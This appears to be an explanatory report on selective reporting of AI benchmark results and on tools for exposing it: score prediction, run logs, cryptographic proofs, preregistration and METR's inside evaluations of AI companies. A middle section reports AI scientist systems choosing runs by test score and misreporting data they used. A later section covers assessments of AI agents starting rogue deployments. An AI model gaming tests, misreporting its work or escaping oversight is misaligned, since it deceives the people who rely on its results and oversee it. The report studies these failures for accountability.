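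A report can also be selective in its choice of tests even if every score is accurate. Suppose a company's model matches its rival on average across 20 tests, but the difference between them varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company publishes only the results of the ten tests most favorable to its model, the model will appear to lead by nearly 4 points. Anyone who re-ran those ten tests would confirm the scores, but would need results from the other ten to detect the selection.

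### Predicting the scores that are missing

Running every missing test is expensive, and some tests aren't available to outsiders. But benchmark scores are related. For example, a model that does well on one reasoning test usually does well on others, so an outsider can estimate a missing score from the published ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed a method for this, called BenchPress, to save the cost of running tests. Its estimates can also help an investigator decide which missing scores to examine.

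The method gives each model two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each benchmark two numbers, *b*₁ and *b*₂. In simplified form, it assumes that a score *s* follows

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) ≈ *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂.

The left side, called the logit of the score, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a model's score has little room to change. The computer starts with guessed benchmark numbers and finds the model numbers that best fit the known scores. It then keeps those fixed while it improves the benchmark numbers, and alternates between the two until the fit stops improving.

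Suppose benchmark X has the numbers 1 and 0, Y has 1 and 1, and Z has 1 and 2. A developer reports 88% on X and 73% on Y but nothing on Z. The logit of 88% is about 2, so *a*₁ is 2. The logit of 73% is about 1, so *a*₁ + *a*₂ is 1 and *a*₂ is −1. The predicted logit on Z is 2 − 2 = 0, or a score of 50%, so the missing result would probably have been the lowest of the three.

To measure the method's accuracy, the researchers hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using five known scores for each model and otherwise only data from before its release. Half of those predictions were within 4.8 points.

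This is accurate enough to tell a weak result from a strong one, but seldom enough to challenge a particular score. If the errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 4.6 points implies a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, and a 90% range of 11 points to each side. A predicted score of 70% would then be compatible with anything from 59% to 81%. (The researchers also calculate a separate range for each prediction, since some scores are easier to predict than others.)

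Those accuracy figures come from scores that somebody chose to publish. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which describes a newer prediction method, points out that scores missing from the original data have no true value to check predictions against. If developers tend to omit a score when it is surprisingly bad, the method will overestimate those scores. The inputs may also be too high, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos prioritized developers' own figures, which they acknowledge may be optimistic.

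An outsider can avoid part of this problem by measuring the inputs independently. The researchers found that five relatively cheap benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 4.55 points. An investigator could run these five, predict the other scores, and then run any test with a low predicted score and no published result from the developer.

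The two numbers account for more than 90% of the variation between models on shared benchmarks. A developer that publishes a few representative scores therefore can't hide much about its model's general ability, but it can hide an unusual weakness, such as poor performance on one kind of coding in a model that is good at everything else. Finding that weakness requires running the test, because it can't be predicted from the other scores.

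### Testing whether omission follows bad results

Missing results are evidence of selective reporting if they are worse than the published ones. To test this, an investigator needs some information about the missing results. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* has such information for a different kind of omission, in which scientists don't report how much computing their AI methods needed. Scientists who gave no figure often still said whether the AI method needed more or less computing than the method it replaced.

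The paper found no link between cost reporting and performance in a chi-squared test (χ² = 0.055), which compares observed counts with those expected if the two were unrelated. However, performance is only a stand-in for cost.

The paper's published tables allow a more direct test. The counts below come from rounded percentages, so they are approximate.

| | Cost figure given | No cost figure | Total |
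|---|---|---|---|
| AI method cost the same or less | 196 | 197 | 393 |
| AI method cost more | 239 | 490 | 729 |
| All comparisons | 435 | 687 | 1,122 |

Authors gave a figure in 50% of cases when the AI method was no more expensive, and in 33% when it was. If cost and reporting were unrelated, the top left cell should contain 435 × 393 / 1,122, or about 152 comparisons. It contains 196. The test adds up, for all four cells,

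(observed − expected)² / expected,

which gives about 31. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this looks like strong evidence that authors omit unfavourable costs.

One reason for caution is that the comparisons are probably not independent. The full dataset has 2,507 comparisons from only 268 papers, or about nine per paper, and an author who gives cost figures for one comparison probably gives them for the others. If each paper gave cost figures for all of its comparisons or for none, there would be only about a ninth as much independent evidence, and the test statistic would fall to about 3.4, just short of significance.

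Scientific fields also differ in how often they report costs. Authors who replaced a simulation with AI gave cost figures in 46% of cases, compared with 36% for those who replaced a traditional statistical method, and AI is usually cheaper than a simulation. This difference alone would make cost reporting about 6 percentage points more common for cheap AI methods than for expensive ones. The actual gap is 17 points, so something else contributed, possibly selective reporting.

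An investigator could use the same approach for benchmark scores, starting with models that outsiders have tested on many benchmarks, including some that the developers didn't report. The investigator would predict each of the outsiders' scores from their other scores for the same model, then note whether the actual score was above or below the prediction. Using the outsiders' scores for every benchmark, reported or not, keeps differences in test conditions from distorting the comparison.

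Suppose this produces 200 results, half above the prediction and half below. If the developers had published 60 of the 100 better-than-expected results and only 40 of the others, the chi-squared value would be 8. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high about once in 200 times. Ideally, the investigator would include only tests that the developers had reported for earlier models, since the developers are more likely to have run those. Some results could still be missing for reasons unrelated to bad scores, such as when a developer drops a test because all models now score near 100%.

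*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares two groups of benchmarks to check whether scores on the prominent ones are suspiciously high. The proposed test would instead check whether the unreported scores are suspiciously low.

The proposed test would often be inconclusive for a single developer. Suppose a developer has reported 20 evaluation results and omitted 20, and the omitted results fall short of their predictions by 5 points more than the reported ones do. With prediction errors of the size found for BenchPress, the investigator would have about a 64% chance of detecting the difference. Combining data from many developers would increase the test's power, but the result would describe the industry and would not identify which company was responsible.

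Even if a company's omitted scores turned out to be clearly worse, the company could reply that it had never run those tests, and the published scores can't show whether that is true.

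## Run records, commitments and cryptographic proofs, 2024 to 2026

A log of every test run would show whether a company had run the tests missing from its report. The most direct evidence on how much such logs help comes from "AI scientist" systems, which log each step of the experiments they run and write up. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah examined whether two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, reported selectively and whether an auditor could detect it.

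### The AI scientist experiment

The researchers invented a new task because the language models inside these systems might have been trained on the questions in existing benchmarks. Each item in the task is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule puts it in the "accept" or the "reject" group. A rule might be that the row has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The AI scientist has to build a program that learns the rule from 20,000 labelled examples. It can use another 5,000, the validation set, to choose between versions of the program. It should use the last 10,000, the test set, only to measure the final version.

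An AI scientist that chooses between versions by their test scores is doing best-of-N reporting. To test for this, the researchers took five runs from the log of each of 20 projects. The first run was the best on training, validation and test data, and the fifth was the worst on all three. They asked the system which run it would select. Then they reversed the order of the test scores, so that the run with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and asked again. They repeated this ten times per project, which gave 200 choices for each system under each condition.

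| | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, real scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the run with the best training and validation results | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Chose the run with the worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems changed their choices, whereas a system that ignored the test scores would have made about the same choices both times. The AI Scientist v2 selected the worst-trained run about half the time once that run had the best test score.

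The evidence is stronger for The AI Scientist v2 than for Agent Laboratory. Their reported chi-squared values are about 180 and 62, but the calculation treats the 200 choices as independent when they come from only 20 projects. If the ten repeats for each project always agreed, the values would fall to about 18 and 6, and only the first would exceed the significance threshold of 9.5. The reversed scores are also artificial. In a real project, the run with the best validation result usually has a good test score too, so the experiment does not measure how much this preference inflates published results.

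The logs and code also revealed information that the papers omitted. In one part of the study, the researchers secretly mislabeled 20% of the test examples, so a program that had learned the true rule would score about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%. In five of its 20 runs, it used only part of the data or made up its own, and the papers did not always disclose this.

In the experiment on choosing four of 20 datasets, The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs where it chose any, it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. A reader of one of its papers would see four datasets with no explanation for the choice, and might wrongly suspect that the system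 had picked datasets that favored it.

### What an auditor found in the logs

The researchers then tested whether a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault, including selection by test score. For each fault, it classified 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Its overall accuracy was 51% when it was given only the paper, about what guessing would achieve, and 74% when it was also given the logs and code.

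The auditor's accuracy in detecting selection by test score rose from 53.5% with the paper alone to 70% with the logs and code. The share of selective projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%, while the share of other projects it wrongly flagged rose from 25% to 27%.

A false alarm rate of 27% is still high. If only 100 of 1,000 projects were selective, the auditor would flag 67 of them and 243 of the other 900, so 78% of the flagged projects would be innocent. Before accusing a project, a person would need to read the log and find the unreported runs.

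The auditor had advantages it might not have in practice. The researchers told it which fault to look for and how to recognise it. They had also planted some of the faults, though mainly for the other categories. They supplied logs and code together, so the comparison does not show how much either would help alone. Most importantly, the systems did not try to keep anything out of their logs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not detect misconduct that never appears in a log. A company that expects an auditor to read its log has a reason to leave runs out.

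### What a useful run record contains

A run record has to let an outsider tell a repeated test from a new one, and a broken run from an unwelcome one.

| What the record states | Selective reporting that it can expose |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Presenting scores from several models as one model's |
| Test version and the questions used | Dropping questions that the model got wrong |
| Prompt, temperature, tools and attempts per question | Comparing five attempts with one |
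| Start time, entered before the run begins | Recording a run only after it has gone well |
| Every score and every individual answer | Publishing the best run or the most flattering measure |
| Reason for excluding a run, when someone gave it, and whether they had seen the score | Looking for faults only in bad results |

The log should record the start and end of a run in separate entries. Many tests produce a running score, so a developer who sees a model doing badly can stop the run halfway and treat it as if it had never happened. With separate entries, an abandoned run appears as a start with no end.

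Exclusions need the most detail, because some are legitimate. Suppose a developer finds that its scoring program rejects correct answers that end with a full stop. It should rescore every run that used the program. If it discards only the two lowest-scoring runs, the record will show that the other runs were scored with the same fault and stayed in the average.

### Hashes and chained logs

A developer that keeps its own log can also edit it, but hash functions make such edits detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

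In a chained log, the developer calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

*c*ₙ = *H*(*c*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*),

where *H* is the hash function. Suppose a developer runs a coding test five times and logs each run. The codes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Score | Previous code | This entry's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0000 | 7c1a |
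| 2 | 83% | 7c1a | e04b |
| 3 | 81% | e04b | 29f6 |
| 4 | 84% | 29f6 | b3d8 |
| 5 | 88% | b3d8 | 51ac |

The developer now deletes entry 3, which has the lowest score. Entry 4 still gives 29f6 as the previous code, but the entry before it now has the code e04b, so anyone who checks the log will see that something is missing.

A more careful developer would recalculate the codes for the last two entries. The remaining four entries would then be consistent, but the final code would be different, perhaps 6f12. Only someone who already had the original final code, 51ac, could detect the deletion. The developer therefore has to send each new code to outsiders as soon as it makes the entry. If it sends the codes once a month, it has up to a month to delete runs unnoticed. In the 1990s a company founded by the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta solved a similar problem by printing a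 code every week in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*, where nobody could change it afterwards.

Now suppose the developer runs the test a sixth time on another computer, scores 79%, and never logs the run. The five logged entries still fit together, and the final code is still 51ac. No calculation on the log can reveal the sixth run, because nothing in the log depends on it.

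Checking a chained log this way means reading every entry, which is slow if there are a million. Large public logs use a Merkle tree instead. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and continues until a single code remains. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million by supplying about 20 codes, one for each level of the tree. It can also prove that the log is append-only, meaning that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Readers still need to compare the final codes they received with one another, since a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

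### Commitments

A developer may want to fix a test plan in advance without publishing it, for example because the plan describes how to test for biological weapons knowledge. The developer can publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the plan's content without revealing it. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can hash the file and check that the result matches the code.

A plain hash does not always hide a file's contents. If the file contains only a test score to one decimal place, there are 1,001 possible files, from 0.0% to 100.0%, and a rival can hash them all almost instantly to find the one that matches. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

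A developer could still report selectively by publishing commitments to ten test plans, seeing which gives the best result, and revealing only that plan. The revealed plan would be authentic and would predate the test. To prevent this, each commitment needs a number in a public log and a date by which the developer must reveal the plan. Readers can then see that the developer revealed only one of ten plans.

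### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

A developer could record a false score in its log. If the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are secret, outsiders can't check the score by repeating the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets a checker confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test scores. Their procedure works as follows:

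1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on every question in a dataset.
3. For each answer it generates a proof that a model with those weights, given that question, produces that answer.
4. It publishes the proofs, and anyone can check them and calculate the score.

A user who later gets a suspicious reply from the developer's service can ask for a proof that it came from a model with the same hash. This would help in a case like Llama 4, where the version on Chatbot Arena differed from the one the public could download.

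Generating the proofs took a lot of time and storage. For a tiny language model with 250,000 weights, a proof for one token (a word or part of a word) took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and needed a 219-gigabyte file. Checking it took less than three seconds. On the same computer, proving the results of a test with 5,000 questions and one-token answers would take about 161 days, although several computers could share the work.

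The developer also decides how much the proof reveals. If it publishes a proof for every answer, outsiders can calculate measures that it did not report. South and colleagues mention facial recognition, where good overall accuracy can hide much worse results for some groups of people. The developer can instead combine the proofs into one that reveals only the overall accuracy. This protects the answers from being copied, but lets the developer prove its most flattering number and conceal the others. The developer also chooses the benchmark.

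### FlashProve and cheaper checks

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that makes this kind of proof practical for a much larger model. Its aim, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, 1.6 million times as many as the model in the 2024 experiment.

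Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a chip common in AI data centres. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify on an ordinary processor. The provider also spends 39 minutes preparing the model, which is enough for about 16 million requests.

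At these speeds, a 5,000-question test with 1,024 tokens per request would take about 13 hours to prove on one chip. The proofs would fill about 94 gigabytes, and checking them would take about 24 hours. FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

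Producing the proofs still takes about 72 times the resources needed to run the model with standard software, and 94 times under the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security. Infobae reports that FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens of context and only models that use part of their network for each token. Many current tests need much more context, especially those in which a model works on a computer for hours.

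The proof also applies to a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Standard software works with rounded decimal numbers and often picks words partly at random, while FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic and no randomness. These differences are enough to change the text. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from standard software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A developer therefore can't run a test in the usual way and get an exact proof of the score afterwards. It would have to run the test on the whole-number version or use a looser check, which accepts some deviations and gives weaker assurance.

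The team proved the method's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

The most useful application for outside evaluators may be confirming that the public gets the model they tested. If a developer changes a model after an evaluation, the results may no longer apply. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that this check received considerable attention at a meeting on AI verification and appears technically feasible with current methods.

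Other researchers have accepted less certainty to reduce the computation required. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, store the intermediate steps of a model's calculation in a Merkle tree and let the checker open a random sample. In a simple version of this check, if 1% of the steps were false, a checker who opened 300 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but would almost certainly miss a single false step among a million.

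*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which a checker can use to detect a change in the model, prompt or numerical precision. The checker has to run the model again to compare fingerprints, so the method suits models with public weights, or evaluators whom the developer trusts with its weights.

### Attested hardware

Some computer chips let outsiders check which software is running on them. When a protected program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider who knows the hash of an approved testing program can then confirm that this program produced a score. The test runs at close to normal speed because the chip does the ordinary calculation and only has to protect and sign it.

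*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 proposal by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, uses such hardware for AI evaluations. The developer supplies its model, the auditor supplies its questions, and neither can see the other's material. The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

Companies already use similar hardware for other purposes. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a Google system in which a server can access the service only after Google has checked the server's measurements. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* proposes using the technology to protect model weights and users' data.

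A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics, whereas attested hardware requires the checker to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. That is a big assumption when the evaluated party owns the computers. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract such keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A developer who extracted a key could forge signatures attesting to any score. The hardware is safer in a building that the developer doesn't control.

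### An authentic result can still be the best of ten

All these methods address whether a particular model really achieved a reported result on a particular test. Selective reporting leaves out other results, so it can occur even when every reported result is authentic. For example, a developer can test ten versions of a model and publish a valid proof that the best one scored 88% without mentioning the other nine.

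The large amount of compute that proofs require does little to discourage selective reporting, because a developer needs a proof only for the result it publishes. South and colleagues recommend running the model first and generating the proof later, so that users don't have to wait. A developer can use the same delay to choose which result to prove. If an ordinary run takes 1 unit of compute and a proof takes 72, an honest developer that does one run uses 73 units. A developer that does ten runs and hides nine uses 82, only 12% more.

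A zero-knowledge proof can establish facts about a calculation that the developer supplies, but not that no other run took place. Proving that would require everything the developer did on every computer it could use, and the developer can't supply all of that as an input. Someone therefore has to make secret runs impossible, or at least likely to leave traces.

One way to get a complete record of runs is to send all tests through a single gateway. This is feasible for a particular test if the developer can't get the questions any other way. An auditor could encrypt the questions so that only an approved program on attested hardware can read them, and have that program add an entry to a public log before every run. If each entry includes the hash of the model's weights, the log would be a complete record for that test, like the host's log in the ImageNet challenge but without the fake accounts.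 The developer could still practise in private on similar questions of its own.

A gateway that recorded every test would have to control every copy of the weights. The developer would keep the weights encrypted and release them only to jobs the gateway had logged. This is a much greater burden, because engineers test models constantly during training. The log might contain thousands of minor checks for each result that matters, and an auditor would need to know which were comparable with the published score.

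Web security offers a partial model. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that don't appear in public append-only logs. A regulator or leaderboard could likewise reject any score from a run that wasn't logged before it started, as the medical journals did with unregistered trials. But while an unlogged certificate is nearly useless, an AI developer can learn a lot from an unlogged run, including which version to submit to the official test.

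### Comparing the log with other records

Without a gateway, an auditor can compare the run log with records the company keeps for other reasons. Computing use is an obvious choice, since a hidden run needs chips, but many tests need too little computing to stand out. FlashProve's figures imply that standard software processes about 7,900 tokens per second per chip with Llama 4 Maverick. At that rate, a 5,000-question test with 1,024 tokens per question would take one chip about 11 minutes.

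A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. If its meters are accurate to 0.1%, their margin of error is 240 chip-hours a day, enough to hide more than 1,300 runs of that test. A single run of a test that needs a thousand times as much computing would also fit within that margin. Computing records can therefore reveal a large hidden project but not a few extra benchmark runs.

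Checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, are more informative about best-of-N reporting. If the company saved 27 candidate versions and the log has test scores for only three, the auditor can ask why it kept the other 24 and how it chose among them. The mismatch alone doesn't prove that the company withheld scores, because some versions may never have been tested.

Access records are more sensitive to small runs. Suppose the developer's storage logs show that a program opened the benchmark file 14 times, but the run log has nine entries. The auditor can ask for the missing five and check which model was running at those times. The developer could avoid this by copying the file to another computer, but that would leave a record too.

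The company produces all these records itself, so it could falsify them. But the records would still have to agree with each other, and different departments may manage storage, computing and model testing. The comparison also requires someone with access to the company's internal systems, such as an embedded evaluator.

Technical systems that let outsiders check computing use are at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a high-level design for parties that don't trust each other. It presents the design so that critics can look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

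### Preregistering AI evaluations

A preregistered AI evaluation would specify the model version, the questions, the settings, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the acceptable reasons for excluding a run. For a safety test, it would also state which result would count as dangerous. Preregistration seems to be rare, judging by Reuel and colleagues' survey.

A developer can still run a public benchmark in secret before registering a test on it, but drawing fresh questions after registration removes much of the benefit. In the earlier example of ten versions of a model, luck raised the highest score by 2.8 points. If the developer chose the top-scoring version in secret and then registered a test on new questions, the expected score would lose those 2.8 points but keep the 4.9 points by which that version really was better than the typical one.

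Another objection to preregistration is that nobody can plan all testing in advance. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and each attempt depends on what they learned from the last. A tester who notices that a model reveals more in Welsh should pursue this immediately, even if the plan doesn't mention Welsh. A rule that allowed only planned tests would make the testing worse.

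Testers can still log attempts they didn't plan. They can also register in advance the number of hours, what counts as a successful attack and when to stop, while leaving the choice of attacks open. If they find something interesting, they can write a precise plan and repeat the test on new examples. The final report would separate the planned results from the exploratory ones, as in a clinical trial.

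The plan matters more when a developer claims that a model is safe than when it reports a danger. If one attack in 2,000 gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the danger is real, however the tester found it. A claim of safety depends on the attempts that readers don't see. If testers report 200 attacks without a success, readers can normally conclude, with 95% confidence, that attacks of this kind succeed less than 1.5% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, a set of 200 attacks has a 13% chance of containing no successes, and a developer that runs ten such sets has a 76% chance of getting at least one set without a success to publish.

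## Evaluators inside AI companies, legal duties and whistleblowers, 2025 and 2026

A developer that runs ten sets of attacks and publishes only the one in which no attack succeeded still has the results of the other nine. An outsider who can search the developer's files and question its staff may find them. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. What the public learns from them depends on their agreement with the company, which usually lets the company remove material from their reports.

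Most of the experience with this kind of access comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the factories for their fees. But it does depend on AI companies for access to their models, which they provide along with free usage. Of the 15 evaluations METR lists, 12 were partnerships with the developer. In the other three, METR tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement.

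### From a checklist to unredacted reports

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Tests of a finished model can't show everything that matters to the conclusion, such as whether training taught the model to disguise its reasoning. METR therefore asked OpenAI to confirm an assurance checklist, a list of statements about the model and its training. METR largely had to take the answers on trust, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

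Even an unverified checklist makes it harder to hide a result. If an evaluator asks whether any internal test produced a much higher score than the published ones, a company with such a score has to disclose it, refuse to answer or lie. A lie is riskier than an omission if an employee later contradicts the company. But the checklist covers only what the evaluator thinks to ask about.

In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would secretly work against the company. METR read the unredacted report, learned what Anthropic had removed from the public version, and agreed with the assessment. But METR said the process would not withstand a developer trying to game it.

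A company can game such a review by leaving a bad result out of both the private report and the public one. An evaluator who compares the two will find every passage the company cut, but not a test it left out of both. To find that test, the evaluator needs access to the underlying records, such as run logs, or a conversation with someone who remembers it.

METR reviewed more of Anthropic's reports in 2026. In March, METR (2026) found that the evidence in an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 was generally clear. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a section on AI taking over AI research, and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to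 such surveys.

For this work, METR had a version of the report with five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It also had a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider with only the public report could have criticised the survey, but could not have ruled out that the five missing passages contained better evidence.

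### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the results of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

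METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to block it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, only to notify them.

The public report opens with a redaction statement, which is an evaluator's note on what was removed from its report and whether that matters to its conclusions. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that importance was a subjective judgement and that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note.

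This kind of statement is useful to readers who have the same question as the evaluator. A detail about one company's safeguards might hardly affect METR's view of the industry but matter a great deal to that company's customers, who can't tell from the statement whether such a detail is missing.

The pilot's "silent exit option" let a company withdraw for any reason, without METR announcing it, until the company had approved the disclosure of non-public information. Since METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave this approval, a company could read the findings about itself and then leave.

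Suppose 20 companies join such a process, ten with good safeguards and ten with poor ones. After reading their private reports, one company with good safeguards and six with poor safeguards leave. The public report then covers 13 companies, of which four (31%) have poor safeguards, compared with 50% of the original 20. This bias can arise even if every statement about the 13 is accurate, the evaluator alters no finding and no company redacts one. It is the same bias as when a bond issuer could pay a rating agency to end its contract and keep an unwelcome rating secret.

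There is no evidence that any company left METR's pilot. But readers of the list of four participants can't tell whether xAI, for example, withdrew, declined or was never invited. As in Dye's model, a company with something to hide benefits because its absence could have an innocent explanation.

An evaluator could remove most of this ambiguity by announcing the participants at the start, as a trial register does. If companies would refuse to join on those terms, it could at least publish how many left. In the example, a reader who knew that seven of the 20 had left could work out that between four and 11 of the original companies, or 20% to 55%, had poor safeguards. That range is wide, but it includes the true figure and shows why the reader shouldn't rely on 31%.

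The option to leave can also affect what an evaluator writes about the companies that stay, because a company may withdraw if the evaluator argues too hard over a redaction. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced both the silent exit option and its choice of which redactions to contest. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

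### Two versions of Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the document as moderately good news, provided that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of it. Readers of the public version have to assume it was not, but METR also had the private version and could check this for the section on automated AI research.

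According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

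"Less than two" is true of both 1.97 and 1.1, so it is vague in the same way as the apple seller's label of "at least three apples". A fully sceptical reader would have assumed the highest number the wording allowed and been nearly right. In Anthropic's defence, a company can honestly write that it has not reached two if it thinks its estimate of just under two is probably too high.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

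This is the clearest example so far of what an evaluator with inside access can add. Independently rerunning public tests could not have revealed the difference, because it was between two descriptions of internal data.

### An assessment without most of its evidence

On the same day, METR released a longer study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had given METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces a list of METR's sources, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing use, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews. METR also met frequently with two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject.

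METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its evidence included a benchmark index on which Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, also with a lot of uncertainty.

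Mowshowitz notes that recent unreleased models raised the benchmark estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, though the earlier figure is within the new confidence interval. He argues that someone who looked only at the public models could believe that progress had not sped up apart from one jump, but that the internal models make this hard to maintain. A developer that publishes scores only for the models it sells, as most do, can mislead outsiders about its progress without hiding a bad score.

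METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material, which they did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

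Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledging that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could guide competitors, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He also said that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions and that he agreed with many of them.

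The safety argument is plausible for information about what makes research faster. It also suits Anthropic financially, because trade secrets lose value when disclosed and KSL reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Even with the redactions, METR's public account was awkward for Anthropic. It said the company was accelerating, when less than two months earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down.

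Readers can believe METR's conclusions only as far as they trust its judgement. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might interpret the same evidence differently, but the redactions prevent other experts from seeing it. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

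In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive to share. The interviews also excluded some topics. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in its latest view.

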